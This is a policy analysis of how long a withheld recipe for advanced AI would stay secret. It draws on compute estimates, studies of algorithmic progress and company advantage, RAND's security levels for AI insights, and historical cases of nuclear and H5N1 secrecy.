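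Byrnes thinks even this is too high, because programmers who understood the brain's method would not have to imitate its neurons. He notes that a laptop can multiply two numbers directly far faster than it can simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator multiplying them. He also cites a programmer who struggled to make a perfectly faithful Super Nintendo emulator run at full speed on a PC with a clock a thousand times faster than the console's, although rougher emulators had run the same games well on the slow PCs of the 1990s. For this reason, Byrnes would cut the brain estimate by perhaps another factor of 100, though he admits that he does not justify the number.

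Byrnes's case is weaker on memory. He first estimated that an adult brain stores no more than about 10 GB of information, partly by comparing the general knowledge in the cortex with that in a language model. He raised the limit to 100 GB after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books. An RTX 4090 has 24 GB of memory, so a system at the new limit might not fit on the card, but Byrnes stands by his original odds.

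Other readers objected that the brain's wiring matters more than what it stores. In the comments on *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, one pointed out that each neuron connects to only a tiny fraction of the others, whereas graphics cards are fast only at dense arithmetic, in which everything connects to everything. By that reader's figures, imitating the brain would take 10^17 FLOP per second of dense arithmetic, or about 100 cards if the limit is how fast they can read memory. A computer engineer calculated that storing one byte for each of 68 trillion connections would fill the memory of about 960 data-centre chips, which would cost perhaps $50 million in total.

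Byrnes replied that a program need not store every synapse separately, since the cortex consists of repeated units that a programmer could write more compactly. Nobody can settle this without knowing the algorithm. But even if the program needed the engineer's 960 chips, that requirement would offer little protection, and the engineer said AI companies could easily afford them.

These estimates are for running a system, but someone who has only the recipe must train it first. Byrnes notes that raising a newborn to be a competent 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much brain activity as a year of that engineer's work. If a brain-like system also needed 20 years of experience, the training run would be quite small. The table adds one higher estimate, the median of 108 forecasts on the website Metaculus for a human-level AI five years after its first demonstration. It assumes chips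 like those in the earlier example.

| Source of the estimate | FLOP per second to run one copy | FLOP to train on 20 years of experience | Chips needed to train in 90 days | Copies on 32,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes | 10^14 | 6 × 10^22 | 20 | 130,000 |
| Top of Carlsmith's range | 10^17 | 6 × 10^25 | 20,000 | 130 |
| Metaculus median | 3 × 10^17 | 2 × 10^26 | 61,000 | 43 |

In the first row, training would cost less than $100,000 at $2 per chip-hour. In the other two, it would require the resources of a large company or a government.

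The 20-year training figure matters as much as the estimate of the brain's speed. Language models need far more training relative to use. In the earlier example, the training run took as much compute as running 350,000 copies for 90 days, or one copy for about 86,000 years. At Byrnes's 10^14 FLOP per second, that much training would take about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. Byrnes also cites Holden Karnofsky, who extrapolated from language models and estimated that human-level AI would need several hundred million years of training. That would take about 10^30 FLOP, which is more compute than anyone has.

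This ratio matters a great deal to a laboratory deciding whether to publish a recipe. Thousands of groups could train the system within months of publication if the 20-year figure is right, but none of them could if Karnofsky's figure is right. Byrnes suspects that the ratio makes little practical difference, because the weights of any trained system would leak sooner or later and people could adapt them cheaply.

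Byrnes's odds apply to the hardware needed three years after the method becomes widely known, and the first version might be far less efficient. His main doubt is that researchers may miss some principle that saves the brain a great deal of work, and make up for it with brute force. But he also notes that people run many more experiments on small clusters than on huge ones. A start-up or university group could well discover the method, and would probably develop it first on the machines it had.

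If Byrnes is right, the overhang is already so large that a few more years of chip production would hardly matter, as he himself concludes. This would greatly weaken Altman's argument for building general intelligence early to use up the overhang. It would also make secrecy the only real obstacle to the recipe's first use.

### Do small developers catch up?

If the recipe instead needs a large cluster, how long small developers stay shut out depends on whether they catch up with the frontier. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares a developer with a fixed budget to one that triples its spending every year. In the paper's main illustration, chip performance per dollar improves 1.36-fold a year and methods improve 2.8-fold a year for both developers. Effective compute (compute adjusted for better methods) then grows about 3.8-fold a year for the first developer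 and 11.4-fold for the second. After ten years, the second has 59,000 times as much as the first.

The small developer therefore falls ever further behind in compute. Whether it also falls behind in ability depends on how one measures ability. Let P(C) be a model's performance with effective compute C, and let a and b be the yearly growth rates of the two developers' compute, with b larger than a. Fogelson and colleagues call a measure "meek" if the gap

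P(b^t × C) − P(a^t × C)

shrinks to zero as the years t go by, whatever the values of a and b. They call it "mighty" if the gap persists.

Every measure with a maximum is meek. No one can score above 100% on a fixed exam, so the leader eventually stops improving and the follower closes the gap. A measure with no maximum is meek only if it grows more slowly than log(log C), which is so slow that most of these measures are mighty. Chess is an example of both. The best programs keep getting stronger, but a cheap smartphone can already beat the world champion, so the gap has closed for anyone who only wants to beat humans.

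The paper illustrates the difference with METR's time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long people take) that a model completes in half of its attempts. It assumes that both developers start level with GPT-4 in 2023 and that the frontier's horizon doubles every seven months. Under these assumptions, the frontier model succeeds at 96% of one-hour tasks in 2028 and the fixed-budget model at 69%. By 2033 the figures are nearly 100% and 97%, but the frontier model's time horizon is about 14,000 hours, or seven years of full-time work, while the fixed-budget model's is 67 hours. Fogelson and colleagues describe these curves as stylised estimates, not forecasts.

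For a dangerous recipe, the first kind of measure is often the relevant one. A model that can reliably guide a novice through making a pathogen is dangerous whether or not a better model exists. If harm comes from crossing a fixed threshold like this, small developers will eventually cross it, and restricting their chips only delays them. Other harms depend on who is ahead. For example, an attacker may need to adapt faster than defenders, and a developer with a fixed budget could stay behind indefinitely.

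Keeping methods secret would slow the small developers, but Fogelson and colleagues point out that they would still catch up on meek measures as long as shared progress does not stop completely. At the paper's rates, a developer with a thousandth of the compute it needs would wait about five years, or nearly ten if secrecy cut the improvement in methods available to outsiders from 2.8-fold to 1.5-fold a year.

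### Who faces a bottleneck today

The table extends the 10^26 example to smaller and larger recipes, with the same chips and the same assumed price of $2 per chip-hour.

| Training compute | Chips for 90 days | Rental cost | Who could use the recipe now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | 3 | $14,000 | Almost any organisation and many individuals |
| 10^24 FLOP | 320 | $1.4 million | Universities, start-ups, well-funded criminal groups |
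| 10^26 FLOP | 32,000 | $140 million | Leading AI developers, cloud companies, major governments, others who can rent a large cluster |
| 10^28 FLOP | 3.2 million | $14 billion | A few of the largest companies, if they stopped most other work |
| 10^30 FLOP | 320 million | $1.4 trillion | Nobody |

The leading developers face a bottleneck only for recipes that need far more compute than the ones they use now. OpenAI could have finished even a 10^28 FLOP run in five and a half months with all the chips it was using at the end of 2025, and Google could have finished one in two months with all the chips it owned. China has 11% of the world's compute, which is probably enough for dozens of 10^26 FLOP runs at once, so the Chinese government does not face a bottleneck at that size either. Universities, small companies and criminal groups do, unless they can obtain the weights or the new method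 works on a model they have already downloaded. For a recipe that needs as little compute as Byrnes expects, the world is already in an overhang, and the only people who face a bottleneck are those who cannot afford about 20 chips for three months.

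## How long would a withheld recipe stay secret?

Withholding a recipe can delay its use only while others lack it. The model of two dates calls the length of that period R.

Others can rediscover a withheld recipe, get it through a leak or theft, or work it out from a product that uses it. Suppose that each of these happens at a steady average rate: a times a year for rediscovery, l for leaks and theft, and i for inference from a product. The average wait until one of them happens is then

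average R = 1 / (a + l + i)

If no product uses a recipe yet, i is zero. If rivals would need a year on average to rediscover it, and a leak would take four years on average, then a is 1, l is 0.25, and the secret lasts about 0.8 years on average. Preventing every leak would extend that to one year, a gain of about ten weeks. If rivals would instead need ten years, the secret lasts about 2.9 years on average, and preventing every leak would extend that to ten. Good security is therefore worth far more for a recipe that is hard to rediscover.

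In practice, the rate at which withheld recipes become known changes over time. Rediscovery becomes more likely as the rest of the field advances, and outsiders can study a product only after its release.

### The compute that rediscovery takes

Researchers have to run experiments to find a new training method, and those experiments require chips. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how much compute these experiments use. Barnett, a researcher at MIRI, listed 36 innovations used to pretrain two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, Barnett added up the compute used to train all the models for the paper that introduced it. Barnett also recorded the speed of the hardware, because some methods need many chips at once but only briefly.

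Developing these innovations often took very little computation. The experiments in the original transformer paper took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, on one machine with eight chips. A single modern chip doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second could repeat them in 28 hours. FlashAttention, a faster way to carry out the transformer's central calculation, took about 6 × 10^20 FLOP, or 18 days on the same chip. Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible number of operations. Some of these nine do the same mathematics more efficiently, so their inventors could check the result without training a whole model. Innovations that took few operations could still require a lot of hardware. For example, ZeRO, a method for spreading training over many chips, needed the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

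Barnett then asked how many of the innovations would have been possible under a legal cap on compute. About half would have been possible if nobody could use more operations than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, and about half if nobody could use more than eight H100s. Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls on chips are unlikely to slow it much in rival countries.

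Scarce compute slows both the rediscovery of a recipe and its use, but it slows use much more. Eight H100s would take about 1,000 years to train the 10^26 FLOP model in the earlier example, but a group with eight H100s could in principle have invented half of the techniques on Barnett's list. In a compute overhang, many groups have enough chips both to search for the recipe and to use it. A secret is therefore likely to last less time in an overhang, which is also when publication would be most dangerous.

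Rediscovery may be harder than these figures suggest. Papers rarely report the compute that went into failed experiments. Confirming that a method works at scale can take far more compute than inventing it, and often happens in later papers. A method's importance may also not show up in a small experiment, as the findings of Gundlach and colleagues suggest. A group with eight H100s would have needed other people's papers for the half of the list that took more compute, and those papers might not exist if everyone kept such work secret.

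But Barnett expects that people short of chips would adapt by running smaller experiments, stopping unpromising ones sooner and looking for ideas that take little compute to test. The figures therefore show what researchers used, which may be more than they needed.

Rediscovery seems to be getting more expensive. Among innovations that took more than negligible compute, the number of operations used to develop a new one has grown about 2.5-fold a year, while the compute a dollar buys has grown only about 1.3-fold. The cost has therefore nearly doubled each year. If the trend continues, the typical innovation in 2028 will take 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. That would cost about $1.4 million at the rental price assumed earlier, too much for most individuals but not for a well-funded start-up. Some of the growth in compute may simply be due to researchers having more chips to use.

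### How rivals copied reasoning models

OpenAI released o1-preview, the first widely available reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. The company said it had used large-scale reinforcement learning to teach the model to think before answering, and showed that results improved with more of this training and with more time to think. But it did not publish the method, and it hid the model's full reasoning from users, partly for competitive reasons.

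DeepSeek released a preview of its own reasoning model about ten weeks after o1-preview appeared, and Alibaba and Google released theirs before the end of 2024. On 20 January 2025, a little over four months after o1-preview, DeepSeek released the weights of its R1 model and a paper explaining how it trained the model.

The core of the recipe was simple. DeepSeek started with its V3 model and gave it problems whose answers a computer could check, mostly in mathematics and programming. The model wrote several attempts at each problem. The training program rewarded correct answers in the right format, then adjusted the weights to make the more successful kinds of attempt more likely. This alone raised the model's score on the AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students, from 15.6% to 71%. R1 itself went through further stages of training and scored 79.8%, about the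 same as the version of o1 that OpenAI had released in December.

DeepSeek later put the cost of R1's reasoning training at about $294,000, excluding failed experiments and the much larger cost of the V3 model. Within days of R1's release, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, used the same approach to train a small model on a simple number puzzle. The model learned to check and revise its own answers for about $30 of computing.

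DeepSeek matched o1's performance using a recipe it published. Nobody outside OpenAI can say how similar the two methods are, but that hardly matters to someone trying to keep a capability from others, because a rival needs only a recipe that works.

o1 gave rivals a head start by showing them that the approach worked. OpenAI also said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on outputs from OpenAI's models. If so, DeepSeek's success came partly from copying. But OpenAI had hidden o1's full reasoning, the most useful part to copy, so rivals could not easily train on it.

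Reuters reported in November 2023 that OpenAI had a reasoning project called Q*, and in July 2024 that the project had continued under another name. If Q* led to o1, OpenAI kept the method secret for at least ten months before the release, and rivals then caught up in about four. A laboratory that never released a product might keep its recipe secret for much longer. One that withholds a recipe on safety grounds but sells access to the resulting system should expect R to be short, especially if the central idea is as simple as o1's.

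The law does little to prevent such inference. American trade-secret law generally lets a competitor work out a secret by studying a product on public sale, according to National Law Review's *Reverse Engineering in the Age of AI* (2025). Courts have set some limits. One appeals court held that using bots to collect millions of insurance quotes was improper, even though the public could look them up. But a company that notices what a rival's model can do and then runs its own experiments is in a much safer legal position.

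### How much of an advantage secret methods give

AI companies have become more secretive since the early days of language models. *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks* notes that the core methods of pretraining used to be public, whereas outsiders no longer know even how many weights the leading models have. Yet Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic kept overtaking one another throughout 2025. Each may have quickly rediscovered what the others knew, or their secrets may have mattered less than their chips.

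Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to measure how much the secrets matter. They collected the training compute and test scores of 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. The test was MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions on many subjects. They then fitted the equation

ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + β × log(compute) + period + company + remainder

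Here y is the model's score. The period term measures progress that all developers share, and the company term measures how much better one developer does than others with the same compute at the same date. The remainder is specific to each model.

For the best models, compute explained 80–90% of performance. Which company developed a model explained between 14% and 34% of the differences in score, depending on the sample of models. Companies therefore have something like a secret recipe, but it matters more for making small models efficient than for advancing the frontier.

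The fitted equation makes it possible to compare these advantages on one scale. Tenfold more compute raises the left-hand side by 0.79. For a model that would otherwise score 50%, the gains work out as follows:

| Source of the advantage | Equivalent increase in compute | New score |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's methods, compared with small developers | 2.3-fold | 57% |
| Shared progress, early 2023 to late 2024 | 7.5-fold | 67% |
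| Microsoft's methods, the largest company advantage | 60.5-fold | 80% |
| Growth in the compute of the best models | about 5,000-fold | 95% |

The same figures give a rough idea of how long a secret remains useful. Shared progress raised efficiency 7.5-fold in just under two years. At that rate, a developer without DeepSeek's advantage would reach the same efficiency in about nine months, even if it never learned what DeepSeek was doing. Microsoft's advantage would last nearly four years. These estimates assume that the developer with the secret stops improving its methods, which a commercial company would not do but a laboratory withholding a dangerous recipe might.

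The company term includes the effects of good datasets and of using larger models as teachers, as well as better methods, so a rival might need the data or the teacher in addition to the recipe. Efficiency also varies among models from the same company. After allowing for compute, company and date, models near the top of the range were 41 times as efficient as those near the bottom, so developers evidently cannot apply their best methods equally well to everything they build.

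The study is a weaker guide to a recipe for general intelligence. All 809 models come from a period when developers shared most of the basic ideas, including the transformer. The comparison therefore shows only how much the remaining secrets mattered, and a company that had kept the transformer secret might have had a much larger lead. The data also end just after reasoning models appeared, so they provide little evidence about secrets in the newer kind of training.

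### Leaks and theft

A developer can keep a model's weights on a few guarded servers, since hardly anyone needs a copy on a laptop. Insights are harder to guard because they can leak from more places. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues explain that a single training method may exist in code, documents, messages between colleagues and the memories of everyone who worked on it.

An important insight can be as easy to steal as a trivial one. The experts RAND consulted pointed out that the idea behind the transformer is compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Someone who learns only the central idea can start experimenting with it, as DeepSeek and others did after seeing o1. A partial leak may therefore let others rediscover the rest within months.

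RAND's researchers identified 44 methods an attacker might use to obtain insights, and asked 20 experts in AI and security how feasible each method was. The experts worried most about people, including employees who say too much in casual conversation. They also judged that even amateurs could use several of the methods, mainly because organisations make basic mistakes.

According to thezvi's *AI #192*, security testers got into Anthropic's internal Slack in October 2026, and both Anthropic and OpenAI do much of their work on that chat service. The testers did no major damage. But a company's messages are one of the places where RAND expects insights to be, and a hostile intruder could have read them without touching the servers that hold the weights.

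Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five levels of security, each designed for a stronger class of attacker:

| Level | Attackers it is meant to stop | Main additions | Cost to the organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur with a few days and up to $1,000 | Basic protections, mostly the same as for weights | Very small |
| 2 | One professional with several weeks and up to $10,000 | Standard good practice everywhere, with sensitive work shared only among the teams that need it | Small |
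| 3 | Ten professionals with several months and up to $1 million, or an insider | Formal compartments, monitoring of staff, no personal devices for research | Noticeable limits on how people work |
| 4 | A state operation with 100 people, a year and up to $10 million | Isolated networks, restrictions on travel, remote work and publications | Changes how the whole organisation operates |
| 5 | A top-priority state operation with 1,000 people, several years and up to $1 billion | Isolated and hardened sites, vetted staff, no remote work, possibly living quarters on site | Security comes before keeping the work going, and government help may be necessary |

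Even the fifth level only "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most of the strongest operations. A recipe for general intelligence would probably attract such operations, since few things would be worth more to a rival state. The hardened sites and vetting programmes can take years to set up, so a laboratory that starts after finding the recipe may be too late.

At the upper levels, the main defence is to divide the knowledge so that no single person has all of it. This is awkward for a recipe, because researchers make progress by combining insights from different areas, and somebody has to assemble the parts before a training run. At the fifth level, nobody who works in one of the most sensitive compartments may work in another. Following this rule strictly would reduce the damage any one spy could do, but it would also make it harder for the organisation's own researchers to improve the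 recipe or notice a fault in it.

RAND's experts agreed about the basic security measures but not the expensive ones. Those with a background in intelligence mostly considered advanced physical protection essential against hostile states, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted it was worth the money. Few disputed that strong security was costly or that determined states were a real threat. The disagreement was over whether the insights were valuable enough to justify the disruption. Their value depends partly on how soon someone else would find them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues observe that some innovations give an advantage for only weeks and others for years.

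The levels are based on expert judgement, and no one has tested whether they would stop the attackers they are meant for. RAND also does not estimate how often insights leak now, so the value of l in the formula is a guess.

Staff can also take what they know to a rival. Lawsuits are a poor remedy because theft is hard to prove, and a rival that pays damages still knows the method. xAI sued OpenAI over trade secrets that former xAI employees had allegedly taken, and a judge dismissed the claims because xAI had not shown that OpenAI encouraged the theft or received the material. Mondaq's *The Black Box Problem In AI Trade Secret Litigation* argues that xAI would have struggled even if the case had continued. In an earlier software case, a court let a claim proceed because the rival's product had the same odd bugs as the original, but a stolen training method may leave no such trace in a finished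 model.

### Rediscovery by AI systems

AI systems that do research could shorten how long secrets last. HeadTopics' *AI時代は「技術を隠す」戦略が通用しない？*, a short Japanese summary of a talk published on 13 November 2026, reports that Joshua Achiam, formerly OpenAI's chief futurist, argued that secrecy will be a less effective defence than it has been. His reasoning, according to the summary, is that a company or state that can automate research doesn't need to steal a rival's technology, because its AI can find the same thing independently. The summary also says that AI has already reached unpublished scientific findings by itself.

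Kosmos, an AI that analyses scientific data, has done something like this. According to the slides for *How to build agents for scientific discovery in 2026*, it reproduced three discoveries from unpublished work and made four new ones. But the research groups had supplied Kosmos with their own experimental data. Drawing the same conclusions from the same evidence is impressive, but much easier than discovering a secret from outside. A rival trying to rediscover an AI recipe would also have to produce the evidence, by training models and comparing the results.

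AI agents are getting better at improving models through further training. PostTrainBench measures how well they do this with open-weight models. The best score rose from 9.9% in September 2025 to 23.2% in March 2026, according to *Import AI 468* (Clark, 2026). By August 2026, a system called Locus, built by the company Intology on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, had reached 44.7%. Given more compute, Locus trained models that collectively outperformed the official version of Qwen3-1.7B, a small model that Alibaba's staff had trained to follow instructions.

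Locus can therefore match some of the work of a professional team without access to that team's methods. This does not show that it could rediscover a major secret, because many good post-training methods are public and an agent can score well by choosing and applying them skilfully. Beating the official release of a very small model is also much easier than reproducing what a leading company does with its largest ones. Still, an agent that can run hundreds of small experiments unattended seems well suited to finding the half of the innovations on Barnett's list that took the least compute to develop.

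For the more expensive half, the agents would need large clusters for their experiments, and running many agents also takes chips. R should therefore fall fastest for large AI companies and governments, which are also most able to use an expensive recipe. A small group with access to good agents would benefit too, but mainly where experiments need little compute, as they might for Byrnes's brain-like method.

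AI could also speed up the other ways secrets get out. National Law Review reports that AI tools already make it much easier to reconstruct a product's hidden workings from its outputs. If these tools become good enough, courts may decide that competitors could readily have found the information anyway, and it would lose its legal protection. Inside a company, an AI assistant with broad access to the code may reveal a method to staff who aren't allowed to see it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say security staff at the leading companies are increasingly worried about this risk.

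A company that loses its secrets sooner may still keep its commercial lead. If AI helps rivals rediscover each method twice as fast, but also helps the company invent new ones twice as fast, the company could stay as far ahead as before. Inventing new methods faster does not help a laboratory withholding a dangerous recipe, because it needs that particular recipe to stay secret for as many years as possible.

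In the formula, faster AI research raises a. For the recipe that rivals would need ten years to rediscover, with a leak every four years on average, a rises from 0.1 to 0.5 if AI makes rediscovery five times as fast. The average secret then lasts 16 months instead of almost three years. Preventing every leak would extend that to only two years, compared with ten before. If a laboratory spent several years building the most secure kind of site, others might rediscover the recipe before the site was ready.

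## What do nuclear and biological secrets show?

Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, although anyone can read about the general principles in a public library. The usual explanation is that governments closely guard the enriched uranium and plutonium that bombs need. If a shortage of chips protects people in the same way, publishing a recipe for advanced AI should be fairly safe while the shortage lasts. Biology is a harder case, because someone who wants to make a dangerous virus needs nothing as scarce as plutonium.

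### Szilard's campaign for secrecy

In Bostrom's thought experiment, nuclear bombs are easy to make, and Leo Szilard probably fails to keep this secret. The real Szilard had mixed success with secrecy. In 1933 he realised that a nuclear chain reaction might release enormous energy, and two years later he suggested that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with one another. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction was unworkable and found scientific secrecy alien.

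In January 1939 news reached New York that uranium atoms could split. Szilard, who had moved there, asked the physicist Enrico Fermi to keep fission research quiet, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" The historian Spencer Weart explains in *Scientists with a secret* that both men wanted to be cautious, but Fermi took this to mean playing down a remote possibility, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the worst would happen.

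By March, experiments at Columbia University suggested that each splitting atom releases about two neutrons, just enough to make a chain reaction seem possible. Szilard and Edward Teller wanted to withhold the results. Fermi thought publication was basic to scientific morality, but he accepted the majority's decision and asked the journal *Physical Review* to delay the papers. Szilard's friends then cabled a plan to Frédéric Joliot's laboratory in Paris. Physicists would still send papers to journals, to establish who made each discovery first, but the journals would not print them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Several leading British physicists agreed, as did a rival group in Washington.

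Joliot refused. He disliked secrecy on principle, but Weart describes practical reasons too. The French could hardly believe that everyone would keep to the pact, which as far as they knew had only two refugees behind it. If someone else published first, the French might lose the money they needed to develop nuclear power. They also expected the manuscripts to reach Germany anyway, and an American press release had wrongly implied that the main result was already public. They thought a bomb was many years away, which was correct for the only kind anyone had seriously considered at the time.

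In April 1939, *Nature* printed the French estimate of the number of neutrons released per fission. Physicists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and both countries began official research. Szilard had persuaded nearly every group that mattered to withhold such results, but he needed all of them to agree, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse.

Szilard had more success in 1940. He held back his own paper on nuclear reactors and persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to hold back one that predicted plutonium. At Szilard's urging, a senior colleague asked Fermi not to publish a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a reactor. That June, two Berkeley scientists published a discovery closely related to Turner's prediction without seeing its connection to fission, and other physicists protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin then persuaded journal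 editors to send papers on fission to a committee of scientists before printing them. Within weeks the committee controlled all American publication on the subject, with no government involvement.

### What the secrecy achieved

Keeping Fermi's graphite measurement secret used to look like the campaign's great success. German physicists had ruled out graphite and relied on heavy water, which they never got enough of. Weart suggests that publishing Fermi's result might have changed the course of the war. Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, reanalysed the wartime data and concluded that the Germans were right about the graphite they had. By their figures, it contained about twice as much impurity as the worst American graphite that Fermi considered. The Americans succeeded mainly because they found an exceptionally pure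 raw material in Pennsylvania. Publishing Fermi's result might have encouraged the Germans to look for a similar material, but it would not have supplied them with it.

Turner's idea stayed secret from some countries much longer than from others. According to *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022), the Germans worked it out about two months after the Americans, and the British by early 1941. The Soviets learned of it from spies in 1943 and only then noticed the Berkeley paper, which had been in print for three years. In the earlier model, R was therefore about two months for Germany and almost three years for the Soviet Union. A laboratory that estimates a single R for all its rivals may be badly wrong about the one it fears most.

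The censorship also hinted at the work it was meant to hide. In 1942 Georgy Flerov, a physicist serving in the Red Army, noticed that articles on nuclear topics had vanished from foreign journals. He wrote to Stalin that Western scientists must be working on a bomb, according to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*. AI companies that suddenly stopped publishing on one subject would give their rivals a similar clue.

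MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarises Katja Grace's study of Szilard, concludes that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German programme in expectation. They may not have made much difference, because the programme fell far behind for unrelated reasons. Ord adds that one of the most important secrets was that a bomb was feasible, since governments hesitated to spend huge sums on something that might never work. The Soviets expanded their programme immediately after Hiroshima proved that a bomb worked.

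### Why control moved to materials

About 80% of the Manhattan Project's budget went to Oak Ridge and Hanford, the sites that produced the nuclear material. Los Alamos, where the scientists designed the bombs, received 4%. Ord warns that spending understates the difficulty of the science, because no government could have hired many more physicists of that quality at any price. But later designers did not need to repeat all of that work.

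In 1964 the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory tested how much easier it had become to design a nuclear weapon by asking two young physicists with new doctorates to do it from public sources alone. A third joined them later. The National Security Archive (2025), which has published declassified records of this "Nth Country Experiment", reports that the physicists communicated with their supervisors only in writing, so that the supervisors could not give hints through their reactions. Working part-time, they finished in about three years. A laboratory official later told them that their bomb would have had an explosive power of the same order as the Hiroshima bomb.

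The three had the advantages of knowing that a bomb was possible, having access to the laboratory's computers, and ranking in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. Nobody built their design, and one of their supervisors stressed that blueprints convey only part of the understanding that weapons work requires. Still, a determined government could find three good physicists much more easily than it could produce the plutonium, which the experiment identified as the major expense. The facilities were estimated to cost $60 million, need several hundred staff, and cost about $10 million a year to run.

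By then, secrecy about basic bomb designs could delay a competent country by a few years at most, so restricting fissile material was a more promising way to stop one. Producing fissile material takes large industrial plants, and inspectors can count it and detect its radiation. Restricting natural uranium was less useful. America and Britain controlled about 90% of the world's high-grade ore by the end of the war, but low-grade ore is so common that they could not have kept control for long.

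Governments continued to rely on secrecy. In March 1979 the magazine *The Progressive* was about to print an article by Howard Morland explaining how hydrogen bombs work. The magazine said the information was already public. The American government replied that some of it was not, and that public facts can become dangerous when combined. The argument about combining public facts could also apply to an AI recipe, since most of its parts may be old and freely available.

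District Judge Warren (1979), in *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, blocked publication of the article's technical parts. He accepted that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, because a hydrogen bomb requires a large and sophisticated industry. But he thought it might help a medium-sized country avoid "blind alleys" and get the weapon sooner. He also reasoned that a later court could correct a mistaken restriction on the press, whereas mistakenly allowing publication could contribute to a nuclear war.

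Warren recognised that a physical barrier protects only against people who have not yet overcome it. A country that already had the industry might lack mainly the knowledge. But his order did not last. The government dropped the case after other newspapers had published similar information, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia, and The Progressive ran the article that November.

### The bird flu papers

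In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, produced mutant forms of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, a common model for how flu spreads among people. H5N1 is highly dangerous to humans but did not spread easily among them, so a version that did might cause a severe pandemic.

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the American government, first recommended that journals publish the conclusions of Kawaoka's and Fouchier's H5N1 papers without the details needed to repeat the work. Selected scientists would have received the full papers, according to National Geographic's *Why did a US advisory board reverse its stance*. After the authors revised the papers and supplied more data, the board voted in March 2012, unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6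 for publishing Fouchier's after further revision. The Dutch government then used export-control law to stop Fouchier from submitting his paper, according to CIDRAP's *NIH endorses recommendation to publish H5N1 studies* (2012), but it later relented. Both papers appeared in full that year.

Both sides in the board's vote wanted to restrict information that someone could use directly and soon to cause great harm, but they disagreed about whether Fouchier's paper contained it. The majority, according to the NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), thought that none of the mutant viruses was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. The minority thought that Fouchier's virus probably was both.

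They also disagreed about the benefits. The majority expected that knowing the mutations would help health officials recognise dangerous strains in birds and choose which vaccines to stockpile. They also worried that other countries would stop sharing data if America appeared to be hiding useful findings. The minority replied that surveillance was too slow to catch such a strain before it spread, and that looking for these particular mutations might distract officials from others more likely to arise naturally.

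The work did not depend on any scarce material that would have given the world years to prepare. Many institutions have the good laboratory and skilled people it requires, and viruses replicate. Both teams had used well-known techniques, and the board expected other laboratories to try similar experiments. So H was close to zero for many readers, and R was probably short too. Little could be controlled once the experiments existed, and the board urged governments to deal with such risks before scientists do the research. A new American policy, issued the day before the vote, required agencies to review federally funded work on 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins, according to CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies*.

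The board had always wanted to announce that H5N1 could become transmissible between mammals, because the virus might evolve that ability in the wild. The feasibility of the atomic bomb was among its most valuable secrets, whereas defenders against bird flu most needed to know that transmission between mammals was possible.

### Comparing compute with fissile material

Several proposals for governing AI rely on the nuclear comparison. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) recommends treating advanced AI chips the way governments treat enriched uranium. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) likens training a model to enriching uranium, since each depends on an input that is hard to produce and possible to regulate. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that both inputs can be counted and come from a concentrated supply chain.

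The nuclear comparison is fairly good when hardware is the bottleneck. A recipe that needs 10^28 FLOP would keep 3.2 million chips busy for 90 days, and the data centres would be hard to hide. For most readers, the recipe would be about as useful as the Livermore physicists' design would be to a country without plutonium. Warren's concern would apply to the few companies and governments that already had the chips.

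A given bomb design needs as much plutonium today as it did in 1967, while the compute needed for a given AI capability falls several-fold a year. If it fell sixfold a year, a capability that now requires 32,000 chips for 90 days would require about 25 chips for the same period after four years. If it fell threefold a year, about 400 chips would be enough. Inspectors who watched only large data centres would miss a cluster of either size.

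Nuclear technology has also improved suddenly. In 1939, physicists who considered a bomb at all thought it would take tons of natural uranium. Within about a year, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, working in Britain, realised that a small amount of one rare form of uranium might be enough. After the war, small teams built working centrifuges that were about 50 times as efficient as other ways of separating uranium. If the compute needed for a given AI capability falls sixfold each year, it falls about 50-fold in a little over two years, and may then fall as much again.

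Many algorithmic insights are more like the centrifuge than the bomb design. Publishing a bomb design doesn't reduce the need for uranium, but publishing a cheaper way to enrich uranium weakens the controls on it. Likewise, a technique that cuts training compute tenfold makes every limit on chips ten times less strict. *Superintelligence Strategy* compares the effect of compute on an AI's capabilities to the effect of the quantity of fissile material on a weapon's yield, which is reasonable only while the methods stay the same. Governments that rely on chip controls therefore have a particular reason to worry about the publication of more efficient methods.

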